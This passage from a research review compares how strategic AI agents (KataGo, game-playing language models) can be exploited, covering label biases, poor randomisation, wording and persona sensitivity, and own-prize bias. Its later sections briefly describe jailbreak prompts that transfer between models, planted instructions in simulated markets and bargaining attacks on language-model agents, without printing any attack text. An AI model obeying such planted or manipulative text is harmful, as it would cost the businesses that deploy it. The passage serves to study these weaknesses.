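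A language model trained this way can also acquire the typical weakness of a reinforcement-learning agent, which is that it has practised against only a few kinds of opponent. When Piche and colleagues rewarded agents for both players' earnings, the agents did almost perfectly with each other but gave coins away to unfamiliar, greedy opponents.

Size matters less than the contrast suggests, at least among language models. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues estimated how deeply 22 models reason about other players in 13 small games. In their statistical model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and each higher level responds to a mixture of the levels below it. A language model's score is the average level that best fits its choices over 30 trials. In the basic competitive game, Llama 3.1 scored 1.30 with 8 billion parameters and 0.99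 with 405 billion.

These scores do not measure exploitability. A player who chooses at random would score zero, yet nobody can exploit that player in rock-paper-scissors. The scores do suggest that a larger network does not guarantee better strategic thinking.

### Why self-play leaves rare mistakes

Reinforcement learning corrects a mistake roughly in proportion to how often the mistake reduces the agent's reward. Suppose one type of position comes up once in a million self-play games, and the agent plays it so badly that a competent opponent would always win. Correcting the flaw would change the result of at most one training game in a million, far too few to notice, but an adversary that can steer every game into that position would win every game.

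Even when the position comes up, a copy that misjudges it in the same way won't punish the mistake, as happened with KataGo and ring-shaped groups of stones.

Finding mistakes like these usually takes a deliberate search. Language models' mistakes are often much easier to find, and many appear on the first move of a game with two or three options, without anyone steering the model into an unusual situation.

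### Good beliefs, bad choices

One such mistake is to judge the opponent correctly and then choose the wrong action. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied this by measuring models' beliefs and actions separately. Their main test used two-player games in which each player had two actions and the payoffs were random, between 0 and 10. The opponent chose each action with a fixed probability that the model didn't know. The model saw the payoffs and the record of earlier rounds, so it could estimate that probability and work out which action would earn more on average.

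The researchers measured the model's belief about the opponent in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the opponent's probabilities from the network's internal activity just before the model answers. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's own statements.

They then calculated what the model would have earned by playing the best response to its own belief. For three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B), this would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 percent of 1,000 games. That figure counts gains of any size, so it is a poor measure of how much the models lost. The loss is clearer in Llama's results. Its actual play achieved only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the belief that the probe found would have captured 96 percent of the rest.

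GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did much better, even though it answered without writing out any reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues had no access to its network, so they used its stated beliefs. Over 300 games, best-responding to those beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5 percent of the games with two actions and 28.1 percent of those with three.

Language models fail partly because they favour certain letters as action labels. When the best action was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 percent. When the best action was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. When the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still favoured the letter A rather than the option listed first. GPT-5.4 mini favoured B.

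Making the belief more accessible to the models did not reliably help them. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the network's activity to push it towards a different belief, the model's play moved in the expected direction in only about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' actions far more but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

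The beliefs also became less reliable as a game went on. The researchers compared each change in belief with the change that probability theory prescribes for the same evidence. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half of its initial value, and the models were reacting too weakly to new moves. In Llama, the opponent's first and most recent moves were easier to recover from the network than those in between.

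Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end, but they didn't test that strategy. Their fixed opponents were not trying to exploit anyone, so the payoffs the models gave up were missed opportunities rather than losses to an attacker.

The language models in these experiments often had a good estimate of what the opponent would do but still chose the worse action. KataGo's failure with rings is nearly the opposite, since its moves are consistent with its evaluation of the position, but that evaluation is wrong.

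### Failing to be unpredictable

Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two copies of GPT-4o mini play single rounds of rock-paper-scissors, 100 for each of seven prompts. The model chose rock 77 percent of the time on average. When the prompt told it to choose randomly, it chose rock 90 percent of the time. When the prompt also said that random choice is the optimal strategy, it still chose rock 87 percent of the time.

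If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an opponent who always played paper would score about 0.66 a round on average across these prompts and 0.86 against the one that asked for random play. The matches did not reveal this weakness because both copies favoured rock, so 64 percent of the games were ties and neither copy did much better than the other. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but newer ones have a related problem.

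Foster's experiments on current models separate the skill of working out which mix of actions to play from the skill of carrying out a given mix. He tested the second skill by telling the models the probability of each option. When the probabilities were unequal, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, after reasoning, each chose the likelier option in all 3,840 replies. A model told to choose one letter two-thirds of the time should instead choose the other letter in about a third of separate trials.

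Reasoning made this worse for Qwen3.8, whose average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. This is probably because each reply came from a fresh conversation, and the more likely option looks like the right answer to any single question. *Failure to Mix* reports the same gap between a correct strategy and its execution in a bioinformatics task, so the problem also occurs outside games.

The pattern changed when the models could see their earlier choices. Asked to choose one letter a third of the time over ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent random choices would do so in only about 12 of 48. An opponent who kept count could tell when the model had chosen the letter three times and predict its remaining choices.

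When the models could use a random-number generator, the average error fell to 3 points or less for all six, which is about what chance alone would produce. The tool let the models carry out a mix accurately, but they still had to work out which mix to play. That depends on the opponent's payoffs, because a player in equilibrium mixes to leave the opponent with no better option. If the matcher's prize for one action rises and the opponent's payoffs stay the same, the matcher should keep choosing each action half the time.

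All six models instead favoured the action with the larger prize. At the highest prize, they chose it about as often as people did in the laboratory experiment that Foster copied, who chose it 96 percent of the time. The models may have learned this mistake from human text, but the similarity doesn't prove it, because anyone who looks only at their own payoffs would make the same choice.

The larger prize also led some models to use the random-number tool less often. Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98 percent of its decisions when the game was symmetric, but in only 7 percent when the matcher's prize was larger. Gemini 3.8 Flash's use of the tool fell from every decision to 38 percent at the highest prize. When the right probabilities are known, Foster recommends giving them to the model along with the tool. In a large game, a solver would have to compute them.

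A reinforcement-learning agent can also choose moves with the wrong probabilities, but it follows those probabilities reliably because ordinary software draws each move from the network's output.

### When the wording changes the move

A language model may recognise a famous game and play the well-known solution without checking that the payoffs are the usual ones. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the labels or the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large.

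Relabeling a game's actions caused few problems for the stronger models. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, scissors beat rock, rock beat paper and paper beat scissors. The newer Claude models played about as well as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponent. Results were similar when the actions in the prisoner's dilemma were renamed "stag" and "hare".

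Changed payoffs were harder. In another version of rock-paper-scissors, a win with paper over rock counted three times as much as any other win. Many models kept choosing the three actions about equally often and finished with scores near zero, which looks safe. But in this version the equilibrium is to play scissors 60 percent of the time, and rock and paper 20 percent each. Against an equal mix, an opponent who always plays paper wins 3 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, for an average gain of 0.67 a round. (These figures follow from the payoffs; nobody in the experiment played this way on purpose.)

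In the altered prisoner's dilemma, cooperating became the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Many models responded by cooperating more, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 still played cautiously and often missed the higher payoff. Georgousis and colleagues repeated most pairings only five times, so small differences between models are unreliable.

A reinforcement-learning agent trained on ordinary rock-paper-scissors would also keep playing the equal mix, and it would lose the same 0.67 a round until someone retrained it. It doesn't take the rules as input, so it can't adapt when they change, but relabelling can't affect its play either. A language model can adapt to new rules immediately, but irrelevant changes in the text can also affect its play.

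Setting a game in a realistic story does not necessarily do much harm. When Sobotka and colleagues presented their games as meetings between the heads of two firms, the models' beliefs showed the same general pattern as without the story. The main exception was that smaller models became substantially worse at working out the opponent's strategy, perhaps because the story added distracting detail.

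The persona that a prompt assigns to a model can also affect how it plays. Jia and colleagues gave models various demographic personas without changing the payoffs. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reasoned more deeply, by the researchers' estimate, when the prompt described them as female. Gay and bisexual personas raised the estimate for GPT-4o and lowered it for Gemini 2.0. The agent's owner normally writes this part of the prompt, so the immediate risk is that a harmless-looking edit changes how the agent bargains. An opponent might try to produce a similar effect by sending the agent a message that assigns it a persona, but this experiment included no opponent who could send messages.

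### What scale, reasoning and tools fix

Extra reasoning helps most when one action is clearly better than the others. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly lacked the letter preferences that Sobotka and colleagues found in other models. Their updating also deteriorated more slowly over a long game. Based on Claude's written reasoning, the researchers think that stating a belief about the opponent makes the model more likely to act on it.

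Reasoning helps much less when the right answer is to be unpredictable. In the symmetric version of Foster's game, all six models, including Gemma 4, chose the first-listed action as the matcher in at least 96 percent of replies after reasoning. There was no good reason to prefer either action, so the irrelevant order in which they were listed determined nearly every choice.

Longer reasoning isn't reliably better. Jia and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote their shortest reasoning in the kind of game they played best, and that long passages often repeated themselves. o1 almost always looked for the action with the best worst-case outcome. This suited competitive games, where its depth score was 4.74 in the basic version, but made it too cautious in the basic social dilemma, where it scored 0.14. DeepSeek-R1 did best in cooperative games, and it tended to assume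 that opponents would pursue their own payoffs without trying to harm it.

Asking older models to think step by step had mixed results. In the basic competitive game, Claude 3 Opus improved the most because it caught its own arithmetic errors. GPT-4o declined the most because it began with a false assumption about the opponent's aims and based its further reasoning on it.

Larger models are also not consistently better. Sobotka and colleagues compared three Qwen3 models and found that the largest was the best on average at inferring hidden facts about a game, but whether the 8-billion or 14-billion-parameter version did better depended on the task. The improvement from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.4 mini is much larger, although those models differ in training as well as size.

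Tools such as random-number generators, solvers and price limits improve language-model agents most dependably when the model has to use them. It is harder to make an agent less credulous this way, because it has to read the other side's messages to do its job.

For reinforcement-learning agents, the nearest equivalents are more search and training against adversaries. Both made KataGo harder to beat, and neither removed the flaw.

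### One exploit, many copies

Every copy of a KataGo network has the same policy at the same search settings, apart from random variation, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. Copies of a language model share their weights but often have different prompts, memories and tools, so an exploit that depends on one copy's particular setup can fail on another.

An opponent can exploit a language model's preference for actions labelled with a particular letter, but the same exploit may fail against another model. An opponent who learned from Llama 3.1 to expect A would often guess wrong against GPT-5.4 mini, which leans towards B. Even against a single model, the exploit stops working if the model's owner renames the actions and the opponent doesn't know the new names.

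Being swayed by one's own prize is a much broader weakness. It appeared in all six of Foster's models, from five companies, and persisted when he changed the letters, the order of the options and the size of the stakes. An opponent who had learned to expect it from one model could have profited from any of the others, or from most of the people in the original experiment. This assumes the same game and similar prompts. Foster leaves open whether the bias persists in real deployments and whether opponents that adapt during play would learn to exploit it.

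An exploit is more worth looking for when many agents share the same weakness. Suppose finding one costs $1,400 and it earns an extra $1 per deal. Against a single agent, the attacker needs 1,400 deals to recover the cost. If 100 businesses use the same model in similar ways, 14 deals with each are enough, and each business may see too few bad deals to notice a pattern.

Text attacks seem to transfer between some models but not others. Researchers have found that prompts that get one language model to ignore its safety training often work on others. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated markets, planted instructions that were not aimed at any particular model often worked on three models but mostly failed on the stronger ones. An attack tuned to one model, like the bargaining attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, may work less well on another.

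In Go, the adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat other programs, but people using the same idea did. This suggests that the exact moves depended on the program being attacked, while many networks shared the underlying misjudgement. The evidence on language models suggests a similar pattern, since each model had its own letter preferences but all six made the own-prize mistake.

The table sets these agents beside equilibrium solvers. The costs come from different games and can't be ranked on one scale.

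| Agent | Typical weakness | Cost of finding an exploit | Transfer | Known remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium solver | Gaps between the simplified game it solved and the real one | In no-limit poker, a hand-written opponent that looked one action ahead was enough | The same method beat four programs, adjusting its bets to each | Solve the full game where possible, or work out the strategy during play |
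| Reinforcement-learning agent | Serious mistakes in positions that self-play rarely reaches or misjudges | For convolutional versions of KataGo, from 0.13 to 26 percent of the compute used to train the victim | Complete between identical copies, weak between different programs unless the attacker retrains or a person adapts the idea | More search and training against adversaries, both only partly effective |
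| Language model without training on the game | Predictable choices, sensitivity to wording, and belief in false claims | As few as five replies per prompt in matching pennies; about 50 training steps before an opponent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B | Broad for the own-prize mistake, poor for letter preferences, mixed for manipulative text | Random-number tools, solvers, price limits, and written reasoning where one action is clearly best |
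| Language model trained on the game | Habits that suited its training, such as greed, unconditional generosity or going all-in too often | Little evidence; opponents trained against Advantage Alignment agents failed to exploit them | Not measured | Varied training opponents, training that rewards reciprocity, and a solver that makes the decisions |
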